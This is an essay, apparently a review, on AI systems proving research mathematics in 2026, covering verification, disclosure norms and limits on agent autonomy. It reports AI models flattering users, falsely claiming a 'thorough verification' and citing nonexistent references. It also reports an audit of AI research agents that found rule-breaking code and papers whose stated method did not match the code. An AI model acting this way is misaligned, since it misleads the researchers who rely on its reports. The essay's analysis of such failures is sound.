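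The three authors verified, simplified and clarified the result. Their checking was the main safeguard against the model's mistakes, and simplifying the algorithm made it easier for others to check. The scale doesn't fit this case well, because the discovery was close to autonomous but the finished paper was not. Alpöge's proof has the reverse pattern, with heavy guidance during the search and no readable paper at the end.

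The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of its input than an ordinary computer needs. Physical Superintelligence, a startup, proved the conjecture in early November using a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

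People posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and built the AI system that searched for a proof. Aaronson, who posed it with Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that experts have worked through and understood it. Because of the certificate, the experts' reading mattered more for understanding the proof than for confidence in the result.

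### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The problem 3-SAT is to decide whether *n* variables, each true or false, can be set so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition involves three variables, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Trying every choice of values takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm needs exponential time on the hardest cases, meaning at least about 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* above 0.

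The hypothesis is false. The new algorithms take 2^*o*(*n*) steps, where *o*(*n*) grows more slowly than *n*, so for any positive constant *c*, they take fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps once *n* is large enough. A stronger version of the hypothesis is therefore also false, and many results that assumed one of the two to show that other problems are hard have lost their support. Whether P equals NP remains open, because 2^*o*(*n*) can still grow much faster than any fixed power of *n*.

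OpenAI released its refutation with a Lean proof on 26 October, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic also had a refutation, and according to its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Claude therefore could not have taken the algorithm from OpenAI's later paper. That two companies' models reached the same conclusion within weeks suggests that the discovery did not depend on one gifted adviser.

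Anthropic's statement covers only the core algorithm, so people may have chosen the problem, built the harness or worked on the paper. Researchers also contributed by posting simpler proofs within days of the results becoming public, as Lance Fortnow (2026) described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

| Case | Steering during the search | Source of the main argument | Checking and explanation | Rough place on the scale |
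|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Lean; no complete readable proof yet | Collaboration, level 4 |
| Cohen–Lenstra, one case | Pagano | Cogentic and Aletheia2 | Lean; two papers | Collaboration, level 3 |
| Minimum spanning trees | Very little | GPT-6.2 Astra | The three human authors | Mostly autonomous, level 3 |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | By the research system | A non-public Anthropic model | Lean; human experts | Autonomous, level 3 |
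| Exponential Time Hypothesis | None before the core algorithm, in Anthropic's case | Claude; separately, OpenAI's AI | Lean for OpenAI's version; simpler proofs by researchers | Autonomous, level 3 or 4 |

The significance levels are debatable, since Feng and colleagues left the details of the scale to the mathematical community. But levels 3 and 4 of their table were empty in early 2026, and all five results plausibly belong there. The result that had the least human guidance is also among the most significant, so major results don't always require expert steering. In every case, though, people had posed the question years before an AI system answered it.

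### What collaborators report from day to day

*The AI Research Assistant* (Bui-Thanh, 2026), a first-person report from February, details the false starts that announcements tend to leave out. It describes about two months of work with Claude and ChatGPT on a much smaller problem, the error in a method for estimating integrals.

The method uses a function's values and derivatives at the two ends of an interval. With first derivatives only, the estimate for the integral of *f* from *a* to *b* is

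(*b* − *a*)/2 × [*f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*)] + (*b* − *a*)²/12 × [*f*′(*a*) − *f*′(*b*)].

The usual formula for its error involves the fourth derivative of *f*, so it gives no guarantee for functions that lack one. With *n* pieces of data at each end, the formula needs 2*n* derivatives. Bui-Thanh, an engineering professor at the University of Texas at Austin, suspected that integrating by parts repeatedly would give a formula that needs only *n* derivatives. Two students spent about ten weeks on the idea and worked out the cases *n* = 2 and *n* = 3, but they could not do the algebra for general *n*.

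The AI systems were most useful for this algebra. One of them tested the students' proposed general formula on *n* = 3 and found it wrong. It also reproduced the students' solutions for *n* = 2 and 3 almost instantly, identified some of the equations as redundant, and then solved *n* = 4 and 5. Bui-Thanh checked these answers and found them correct.

The failures were of several kinds:

- Asked to check a proof, one system replied that it was correct and added "Nice work." The proof was in fact sound, but the praise made Bui-Thanh suspicious enough to ask for a check of every step. The second answer was detailed and sped up the review.
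- Asked to correct the students' general formula, a system announced that it had completed a "thorough verification" and gave a formula with factorials missing. Integrating 1 three times gives *x*³/3!, for example, not *x*³. The other system gave the right formula.
- On a simple test question, one system gave a wrong proof and corrected it only after Bui-Thanh objected.
- Some correct proofs were needlessly long, and in a separate project some suggested references did not exist.

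Each system could have misled someone who trusted its first answer. Because Bui-Thanh knew the subject, it took little effort to guard against this by asking for the steps, trying a small case, or putting the question to a second system. Two systems that agree may still share an error. The two proofs of one result used the same notation, which Bui-Thanh took as a sign of similar training data.

Bui-Thanh proposed that people formulate the problem, set the strategy and verify everything, while AI handles algebra, explores possible proofs, searches the literature and prepares the text. This was sound advice for the models of that winter, but by November it no longer described the most advanced work, in which Claude supplied central ideas for the Riemann hypothesis and GPT-6.2 Astra did the same for spanning trees. The advice to verify has held up better, although Lean now does part of the checking.

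Bui-Thanh's report and Alpöge's note both describe successful projects by experts who could recognise a promising idea or a suspicious formula, so neither is typical of ordinary use. A mathematician whose project failed because a chatbot misled them would have less reason to publish an account of it.

### Guided and unguided attempts at the same problem

The session with about 60 coordinated agents and "hostile" referees, which Anthropic described in August 2026, provides an informal comparison. It began when a non-mathematician asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, according to Scientific American, and did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised a lower limit on the share of zeros with real part 1/2 to 67.2%. The number theorist James Maynard saw no way for any of these approaches to prove the hypothesis.

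Claude drafted a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined the result, while Claude and another employee, Eric Easley, formalised it in Lean. People therefore still did much of the assessment, although no expert had steered the search.

Three months later, with Alpöge choosing the direction, Claude succeeded. His guidance may have made the difference, since Maynard's remark suggests that the unguided search was in the wrong place. But OpenAI had published its October results in the meantime, and the two efforts may have used different models and very different amounts of computing. One failure and one success are not enough to show how much of the difference was due to Alpöge.

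First Proof's February round provides another rough comparison. Aletheia solved six of the ten problems on its own, and OpenAI's model solved about five with some guidance from staff. The systems were different, so these results don't show that guidance was useless.

Even the label "unguided" can be disputed. Scientific American reported Tristan Buckmaster's allegation that news of his and Alpöge's guided work had reached OpenAI before the company finished the Navier–Stokes problem with a single prompt. In a further Scientific American report (2026), OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied any influence, saying that the company had not used "their prompt or proofs" to prompt its models. OpenAI says that rumours of a solution led it to start work. Just knowing that a problem has been solved is useful, because it justifies putting far more resources into the search.

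Models also learn from human mathematics during training. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Tim Gowers observed that OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he did not think those people should receive credit for the solution. A claim of "no human input" can therefore mean only that humans gave no input during the run.

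Most accounts of how much an AI did on its own come from the people or companies that announced the result, and outsiders can rarely check them. A company that sells a model benefits if the model appears to work alone. Academic authors may prefer to stress their own part, although Khanna and his colleagues did the opposite. Author lists are little help. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI signs its recent papers as a company, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names people.

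The selection effect would remain even if all reporting were completely honest. Suppose experts guide 50 attempts and 20% succeed, while companies launch 4,000 unguided attempts and 5% succeed. The public sees ten guided successes and 200 unguided ones, so about 95% of the successes are autonomous, even though guidance quadrupled the chance of solving a problem. Experts also tend to choose problems they already have a promising idea for, which would make guidance look more useful than it is.

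A direct test would give one model the same problems and computing budget with and without an expert adviser, and record every message the adviser sent. Few if any researchers have done this for research-level mathematics. If the guided and unguided attempts used different problems, detecting a rise in the solve rate from 50% to 70% would take about 93 problems for each condition, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. First Proof has ten problems per batch, and each guided attempt could occupy a specialist for weeks. Having the model attempt every problem both ways should require fewer problems. Unlike a human solver, a model can start again with no record of its first attempt.

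## How mathematicians organise checking, disclosure and responsibility

Mathematicians expect a paper's authors to understand its argument, to have checked it themselves and to take responsibility for everything in it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the nine members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), calls this one of the field's most important scholarly norms. It saves readers a great deal of work, because someone who has spent a year on a proof will usually have found most of its errors before a referee spends eight to ten hours on it. Authors also present important results in talks, where colleagues can ask about any step they doubt.

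A person can now prompt an AI system, receive a 60-page proof and post it without understanding any of it. The referee may then be the first human to read the proof, and nobody can explain it at a seminar. In 2026 mathematicians proposed several remedies, most of which rely on voluntary cooperation.

### More papers than referees can read

*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) reports that SODA, a leading conference on algorithms, received about 50% more submissions than expected for its 2027 meeting. Of the 42 papers assigned to Kretschmer, who was on the programme committee, at least 12 were low-quality and relied heavily on AI.

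That is 29% of the pile. If the same share held for the whole conference, about 43 of every 150 submissions would be of this kind, which would account for most of the 50 the organisers had not expected. But one reviewer's pile is a small sample, and some weak papers arrive every year.

Kretschmer could dismiss half of the 12 without consulting outside experts, but the others were harder to detect. One received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and missed that the later proofs had no substance. SODA's reviewers need to read only the first ten pages, a common rule at such conferences. The rule is a sensible way to save time if good opening pages indicate care throughout, but a language model can write a fluent introduction even when the proofs that follow have no substance.

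Another group submitted a paper and then admitted, in their reply to the reviewers, that they had never read it. They were testing whether AI-generated papers could get past human referees, and they planned to train their system on the reviews.

The submission deadline fell around the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6, so most of these papers probably came from older models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may take longer to find.

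Sloman (2026) reported in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's Committee on Publishing, told Sloman that AI can be extremely useful, but that this benefit was becoming small compared with the "huge mess around it".

### What repositories, journals and conferences require

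Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, a free repository whose moderators screen submissions but do not referee them. Since January 2023, arXiv has required authors to report any significant use of generative AI and to take full responsibility for a paper however they produced it, and it does not let them list an AI tool as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, took much the same position in February 2023. A paper that names Claude as its author, as Anthropic's recent ones do, would not meet either standard.

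SODA also required authors to disclose their use of AI, but Kretschmer judged the rule too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it wasted a lot of reviewers' time and rarely faced a penalty. Few of those who complied gave enough detail to help reviewers.

Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosures, and the essay itself has one. It names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists four uses:

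- finding examples of earlier computer use in mathematics;
- searching for legal precedents;
- recalling words from their definitions;
- helping with the bibliography.

Disclosure can help a referee decide where to look for errors. A referee who knows that a model wrote the central argument, for example, has reason to open every paper cited there, because models often misquote theorems. Careless or dishonest authors are the least likely to disclose anything, but a clear rule would still be useful against them. A committee could reject a paper because its authors had not read it, without first finding the mathematical error.

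The Erdős Problems site relies on public discussion instead of appointed referees. Anyone can post a proposed solution in the comments on a problem, where other users look for mistakes and earlier proofs. The site separately marks solutions that have a Lean proof. Terence Tao also started a public list of AI contributions to these problems, which separates full solutions from partial and incorrect ones and records whether somebody has since found the result in the literature. This record is useful because referees often miss earlier solutions, which may come to light months after everyone has agreed that the new proof is correct. The arrangement works because each problem is short and has an interested audience, whereas a long paper in a narrow field might attract no comments.

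Kevin Buzzard's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026) describes the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members commit to not publishing AI-generated work. Members can also choose an "AI-free" option that rules out any use of AI in their research.

### How the Advisory Group arose

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September 2026. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about the conflict between the aims of AI companies and those of mathematicians. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) wrote that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions and that the signatories felt it was too urgent for a wider consultation. The declaration had nearly 8,000 signatures by 22 September.

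In response, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead, and invited others to join. The nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Ravi Vakil, Melanie Matchett Wood and the physicist Edward Witten. Gowers had published his reasons for not signing the declaration.

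The group's urgent first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release its model's proofs. In a statement on 21 September, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI said that a model it had begun training on 28 August had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems besides Navier–Stokes. It did not publish the proofs that day.

Some mathematicians doubted that a group with this origin could be independent. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) replied that the members are unpaid, that nobody else takes part in their discussions, and that they have signed nothing that limits their public statements apart from ordinary confidentiality terms. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides legal and technical support. Hairer acknowledged that nine people could not represent the whole field, that companies were free to ignore them, and that a company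 might use their advice for publicity. But he argued that refusing a company's request for advice would have made it hard to complain later about how the company behaved.

In a comment on Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi objected that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had wanted to meet academic standards. He thought mathematicians would do better to organise among themselves. AGMAI took a small step in that direction with a survey on how AI companies could responsibly release mathematical results, using OpenAI's unpublished proofs as the case. More than 600 people replied in about a week.

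AGMAI wrote that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong views are more likely to answer such a survey. The result therefore suggests that the recommendations had substantial support, but it is weaker evidence that most mathematicians agreed with them.

### Two routes to publication

AGMAI published its recommendations on 29 September. It first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The rest of its advice covers what to do if they continue, and differs depending on whether anyone understands the proof.

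If a mathematician fully understands the result and takes responsibility for it, the traditional rules apply. That person should post a preprint, submit the paper to a journal and give talks about it.

If a company releases proofs that nobody understands yet, it takes on duties that would normally fall to an author. Before the release, it should have its models search the literature for related ideas and rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a readable introduction and precise statements, even if the models cannot reach the standard expected of a person. AGMAI argues that language models now make these improvements easy, so mathematicians should not have to make them afterwards.

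The company should also publish enough information for others to judge how each result came about: the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. When a company releases many results together, it should explain how it chose the problems and say how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve, so that readers can work out a solve rate.

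AGMAI wants companies to formalise proofs as far as possible and to supply a challenge file for comparator, so that outsiders can check the theorem against a trusted statement. If formalisation would delay the release too much, a company can publish without it, as long as it states clearly which parts have and have not been formally checked.

Finally, the company should help pay for the work of understanding the results, with more support for important and complicated ones. AGMAI does not want companies to direct that work, so existing nonprofit institutions should decide who receives the money.

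### What OpenAI published a week later

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October and said that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models closed to outsiders | Testing continues; OpenAI says it is working towards releasing the model |
| Credit earlier ideas and write readable papers | Improvements promised for future releases |
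| Use a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with a procedure for revisions; the company is exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Name the model | An unnamed internal model, the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof |
| Give the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Provided for ten results |
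| Give the time and cost for each result | One average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formalise proofs where possible and state the status of each | Lean code for about 290 theorems, with more to follow |
| Report failed attempts | A total of about 4,000 problems attempted |
| Fund human understanding through independent institutions | Workshops, conferences and special programmes promised, with details to follow |

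OpenAI came closest to meeting the recommendations where a single figure could cover the whole release. The most valuable of these figures is the number of problems attempted, which the company had left out in August. AGMAI's request may have had some influence on its inclusion, although others had also criticised the omission.

OpenAI did much less where each result needed its own documentation. Only ten of the 372 families of results came with prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues objected to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces", but AGMAI had asked only for summaries. The main shortcoming is that the other 362 families have no summaries.

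*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the results on Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The warning was accurate, since OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, but it was too general to help readers decide which of some 400 unformalised manuscripts to distrust. Lean code does not guarantee that a paper's main result has been checked either, because the code does not always state that result.

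Seven days was a short time to rewrite 722 manuscripts, even with AI. But OpenAI had already waited two weeks since announcing that the first 100 or so results existed, and AGMAI had asked for the rewriting to be done before the release. Ten days after the release, seven specialists in formal proof led by Jeremy Avigad called most of the manuscripts "impenetrable".

### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) makes a wider set of proposals and predates the events of that September. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met at Leiden University in September 2025, and a working group of 16 spent eight months writing the declaration. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

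The declaration leaves responsibility for a paper entirely with its human authors, including responsibility for the accuracy of its citations. Authors who use AI should:

- describe the tools and computing resources they used in a separate section of the paper;
- look actively for the human work behind the AI's ideas, and say so if they cannot identify it;
- make refereeing easier with precise references and, where practical, formal proofs;
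- give neither credit nor responsibility to an AI system.

Referees should also disclose any use of AI in their reviews. The working group wants professional societies to set stricter standards for AI-generated results, such as a human description of the central argument, formal verification where appropriate, or an outside review before submission. The societies should insist on peer-reviewed publication, because a press release or blog post does not give other experts what they need to evaluate a claim.

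The results of autumn 2026 meet these standards to varying degrees. The paper on minimum spanning trees largely meets them, since its authors checked the algorithm and disclosed the AI's part in it. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has excellent formal verification, but no human has yet fully explained its central argument. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, so no individual is visibly responsible for any of them.

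Jim Portegies, who convened the working group, was also concerned about secrecy. He told Sloman that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish its methods in a peer-reviewed journal after announcing in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three Olympiad problems. In 2026, several generations of models would be released during a delay that long.

Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, argued that the recommendations preserve the culture of mathematics more than its values. Bachman would rather mathematicians adapt by finding new ways to recognise human contributions, setting new standards for publication and tenure, and developing methods for evaluating correct and important results that people may not be able to understand. This criticism applies more to the declaration's insistence on journals, which preserves an institution that already has too few referees, than to disclosure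 and accurate citation, which would be useful under almost any system of publishing.

### The Harvard summit

Universities mostly reward mathematicians for proving new theorems. Checking or explaining someone else's proof earns much less credit, which is a problem when AI systems produce proofs faster than anyone can read them. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to discuss this and related problems.

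In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), the participants recommended placing less value on being first to prove a result, particularly if an AI tool could find the proof with little effort. Hiring and promotion committees should give more credit for other work:

- turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics;
- formalising results and maintaining shared libraries;
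- posing good questions and opening new directions;
- proving something independently, even if an AI system has also proved it.

They also suggested that papers should cite whichever account of a result most helps the reader. This would reward a mathematician who spends a year writing a clear version of an AI-generated proof, since later authors would cite that version.

The participants kept close to the traditional norm on responsibility. Large groups could list who did what, as laboratory scientists do. Otherwise, the authors should together understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, and "neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility". An author therefore could not excuse a misleading theorem by saying that Lean had accepted the code.

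Departments could adopt many of these suggestions immediately, but committees would have to do more work, because judging whether an explanation is good is harder than counting theorems. If only one department changes its criteria, its young mathematicians may also be at a disadvantage when they apply elsewhere.

### Formalising mathematics well

AI systems can now translate proofs into Lean so quickly that some enthusiasts want to formalise all of mathematics at once. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) share the goal but fear that haste would do lasting damage. They argue that few people doubt well-known theorems, so formalising them is valuable mainly if others can use the result to do more mathematics.

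Avigad and colleagues' main example is Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing. In February 2026, while a group of mathematicians was formalising her eight-dimensional result, the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof with AI. The group tried to clean up the company's code but found it easier to throw it away and write a better version, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect that the 13 million lines of Anthropic's Fermat proof will also have little lasting value. Buzzard is continuing his own formalisation of a more modern proof.

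One proposal is a large, coordinated effort to build a library of good definitions and theorems that covers mathematics up to the research frontier. AI systems would write formal proofs as they worked, test each step with Lean and discard any reasoning that failed. Participants at the Harvard summit similarly wanted subject experts to guide work on building reusable libraries.

Good libraries would also make AI results easier to check, because once experts have examined a definition in a shared library, nobody has to examine it again for each new theorem. OpenAI's theorem on the zeros of the zeta function has a Lean statement only nine lines long, because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. Leech and colleagues saw little room for manipulation in that statement. By contrast, the formal classification of finite simple groups depends on thousands of lines of new definitions.

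Avigad and colleagues write that a "lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all". This seems too strong as a general rule. Published proofs sometimes contain serious errors, and even an ugly formal proof would settle whether the theorem is true. Avigad and colleagues recognise this value for new results, crediting the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes theorem with removing doubt about a paper that few people could follow. Their warning is most convincing when a theorem is already beyond doubt and poor code would discourage others from formalising it properly.

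### Is a Lean certificate enough?

The debate is about whether people still need to understand a proof that Lean has checked before mathematicians treat the problem as solved. Hardly anyone involved thinks that Lean's checks are less reliable than a referee's.

The best argument for relying on the certificate is that results that assume the Riemann hypothesis depend only on whether it is true, and a formal proof is better evidence of that than one expert's reading. If mathematicians had to wait until a person understood the proof, they would have to treat the hypothesis as open even though almost nobody doubts it.

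Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as a valid proof has changed before, as geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation and later to computer-assisted proofs. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups took decades and thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects AI proofs to be another stage in this development, with many mathematicians working together to interpret them.

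The classification is an imperfect precedent, though, because people wrote each part of it and could answer questions about that part, although no single person could take in the whole. For much of Alpöge's proof, nobody could answer such questions on the day he released it.

Benjamin Friedman argued in an essay on Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians who stop once a proof is certified miss the chance to learn why the result is true. He drew on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step that is not compelling. Lean can do the sceptic's checking more strictly than any person, but a human sceptic also learns from the exchange. Friedman's example, from the mathematician David Bessis, is the claim that a straight line crosses a circle at no more than two points. Anyone who tries to picture a line that crosses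 at three will soon see why it is impossible, whereas a message that the proof has passed would show them only that the claim is true.

Buzzard is much more enthusiastic about AI but described a similar loss. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation, and its rank measures how many independent solutions it has in fractions. When Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank 29, they explained the geometry behind it. Newer examples of rank 30 and 31 came with only their equations. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist who refuses to use AI, said of these, "we didn't *learn* anything really".

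Critics on social media have accused mathematicians of valuing understanding only since AI began to prove hard theorems. Buzzard rejected this charge. The best-known statement that understanding matters is a 1994 essay by William Thurston, and in Buzzard's experience prize-winning results have long brought new understanding as well as a new theorem. Still, he thought that a few years ago many mathematicians would have agreed that the biggest prizes go to whoever proves the hardest theorems, so the criticism has some basis.

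Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, and Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified. They still disagree, mostly about the order of events and who does the work. Nguyen holds that people can publish and use a verified theorem now and understand it later. Friedman objects to calling a problem "solved" on the day of release, before mathematicians have had a chance to examine the solution. AGMAI's two routes are a practical compromise, because a company may publish a proof that nobody understands but must then help pay for the work of understanding it.

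### The case for releasing results at once

There is also a case for publishing AI results immediately, whatever state they are in. From 21 September to 6 October, mathematicians knew that OpenAI had solved more than 100 open problems but did not know which ones. A doctoral student could have spent those two weeks on a problem that the company had already solved. Taking months to polish the papers would have prolonged that risk.

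Releasing work before its producers have finished explaining it also lets others find errors and build on it. OpenAI withdrew its three faulty manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Alpöge and Claude probably used a result from the same release in their proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of the first ones.

However, a quick release shifts work from the company to its readers. An hour of computing spent tidying a manuscript might save each of 50 readers several hours. Errors can also spread, especially when manuscripts in the same release depend on one another. The Leiden working group made a related point about the choice of AI tools, suggesting that preserving the values of mathematics may be worth a delay in results.

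AGMAI tried to satisfy both sides. It wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible, even without a formalisation if that would take too long, but it still expects a literature search and a readable text first. The right balance probably depends on whether there is a formal proof. Alpöge's proof came with almost no explanation, but others could confirm it within a day by running software. Readers of a long manuscript without Lean code cannot check it this way, and some may build on a false theorem before anyone finds the mistake.

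## The argument for limiting the autonomy of AI agents in high-stakes technical work

A mathematician who builds on a false theorem usually loses only time, but changing a security system because of a false theorem can lead to much greater losses. An AI agent with permission to change the system could do so before anyone had read the proof. The errors that AI systems make in mathematics therefore matter to people deciding how much freedom to give agents in other technical work.

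### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument for making agents wait has four premises:

1. The system is sometimes wrong.
2. Its errors are hard to see.
3. Relying on a wrong result is costly.
4. People, with suitable tools, catch enough errors to repay the effort.

The conclusion is that people should verify results before anyone, human or machine, acts on them.

The argument needs all four premises. A route planner is often wrong, for example, but a driver soon notices and loses ten minutes, so nobody needs to approve each route. Each premise is also a matter of degree, so the conclusion can hold for one kind of work and fail for another.

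### Finding a result and acting on it

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) placed agents on a scale, from programs in which a model only produces text to "fully autonomous" agents that write and run new code. They compared the benefits and risks at each level for values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that most risks grew as users gave up control, and found no clear benefit of full autonomy to offset those risks. They recommended semi-autonomous agents, which people can still overrule.

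They cite a false alarm, which they date to 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading towards North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems.

In mathematics, autonomy now has a clear benefit. An internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Whether this counts against Mitchell and colleagues' argument depends on what they mean by full autonomy. On their scale, any agent that creates and runs code is fully autonomous, but their text adds "beyond predefined constraints". An AI prover that runs its own programs inside a sandbox is therefore fully autonomous according to the scale but not according to the text.

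Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its ability. They also distinguish autonomy, which is how far an agent works without its user, from agency, which depends on what its tools let it do. An agent that runs a calculator all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy but little agency. Many AI provers are similar, because they may search for days but produce only text that people can read or ignore.

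A limit on finding would make an agent ask permission during this search. A limit on acting would apply later, when somebody wants to publish the result, install the code or change a machine's settings. The four premises mainly support limits on acting, because a wrong proof that nobody relies on wastes only computing time. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list five roles for a user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A person could be an observer while the agent searches and an approver when it is ready to act.

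The boundary between mathematical work and action is not always clear. Compiling a stranger's Lean file can run other programs, so even checking a proof may involve taking an action. A method for breaking a widely used cipher is dangerous as soon as the wrong person reads it. In such cases the limits have to start earlier, with what the agent can connect to and who can see its output.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that the dangers Mitchell and colleagues describe are real, but defends agents that act for their users within a delegated scope and with authenticated credentials. These restrictions limit the damage an agent can do, but they do not ensure that its reasoning is correct. An agent authorized to replace a company's encryption could still do so because of a false theorem.

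### How often is the system wrong?

Autonomous runs already succeed, which is a good reason to let them continue, but the first premise is about how often a system is wrong when it offers an answer. Even in First Proof's October test, the best harness failed one problem in ten and the best single model failed three.

A longer proof has more places to go wrong. If each step of a 100-step proof independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

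The independence assumption doesn't hold for real proofs, and this can raise or lower the answer. In each row below, 1% of all steps are wrong and every proof has 100 steps.

| How the wrong steps are spread | Proofs with no wrong step |
|---|---|
| Exactly one in every proof | 0% |
| At random, independently | 37% |
| Ten in one proof out of ten, none in the others | 90% |
| All 100 in one proof out of 100, none in the others | 99% |

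Errors cluster when a model repeats the same misconception or when later steps use a false lemma. For a given error rate per step, clustering puts the errors in fewer proofs, so more proofs are free of them. Uneven difficulty can lower the share of error-free proofs. If 99 routine steps are each 99.9% reliable and one hard step is 10% reliable, the average is still 99%, but the chance that all 100 are right falls to about 9%.

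A wrong step does not always ruin a theorem. The step may be unnecessary, or the authors may be able to repair it, as OpenAI did for 14 of its October manuscripts. An error may also lead to an obvious contradiction a few lines later, which prompts the author to go back. So an error rate per step is not enough to work out how reliable a long proof is, and someone has to grade complete proofs.

Clustering also affects how well checking works. If a reader has an independent 30% chance of noticing each wrong step, they will miss the error in a proof with one wrong step 70% of the time, but they will miss all the errors in a proof with ten only about 3% of the time. If all ten come from a misconception the reader shares, however, the reader may miss every one.

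### Faults in papers that read well

The second premise has support from outside mathematics. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited 75 papers that five AI systems had produced from start to finish. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computer engineering problems, such as sending data cheaply between cloud computing regions. All five systems used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model.

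The audit reran the code to check the paper's score, looked for code that broke the rules of the task, searched scholarly databases for every reference, and compared the method described in the paper with the code.

| System | Scores confirmed | Papers with rule-breaking code | References that do not exist | Papers whose method matches the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
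| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score check excludes one problem whose scores depend on the computer used. AI Scientist-v2 did badly on the rule-breaking and method checks partly because its design suits a different kind of task. Still, more than half of the papers from the other three older systems described a method that did not match their code.

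The quality of the writing did not reliably reveal these faults. An automated reviewer scored the papers from 1 to 4, and each system's average was between 2.5 and 3.1 for clarity but only between 1.1 and 2.3 for soundness. One DeepScientist paper treated a higher cost as better, so the worst result, 1,035.1, looked like the best. Someone reading only the paper could easily have missed this error.

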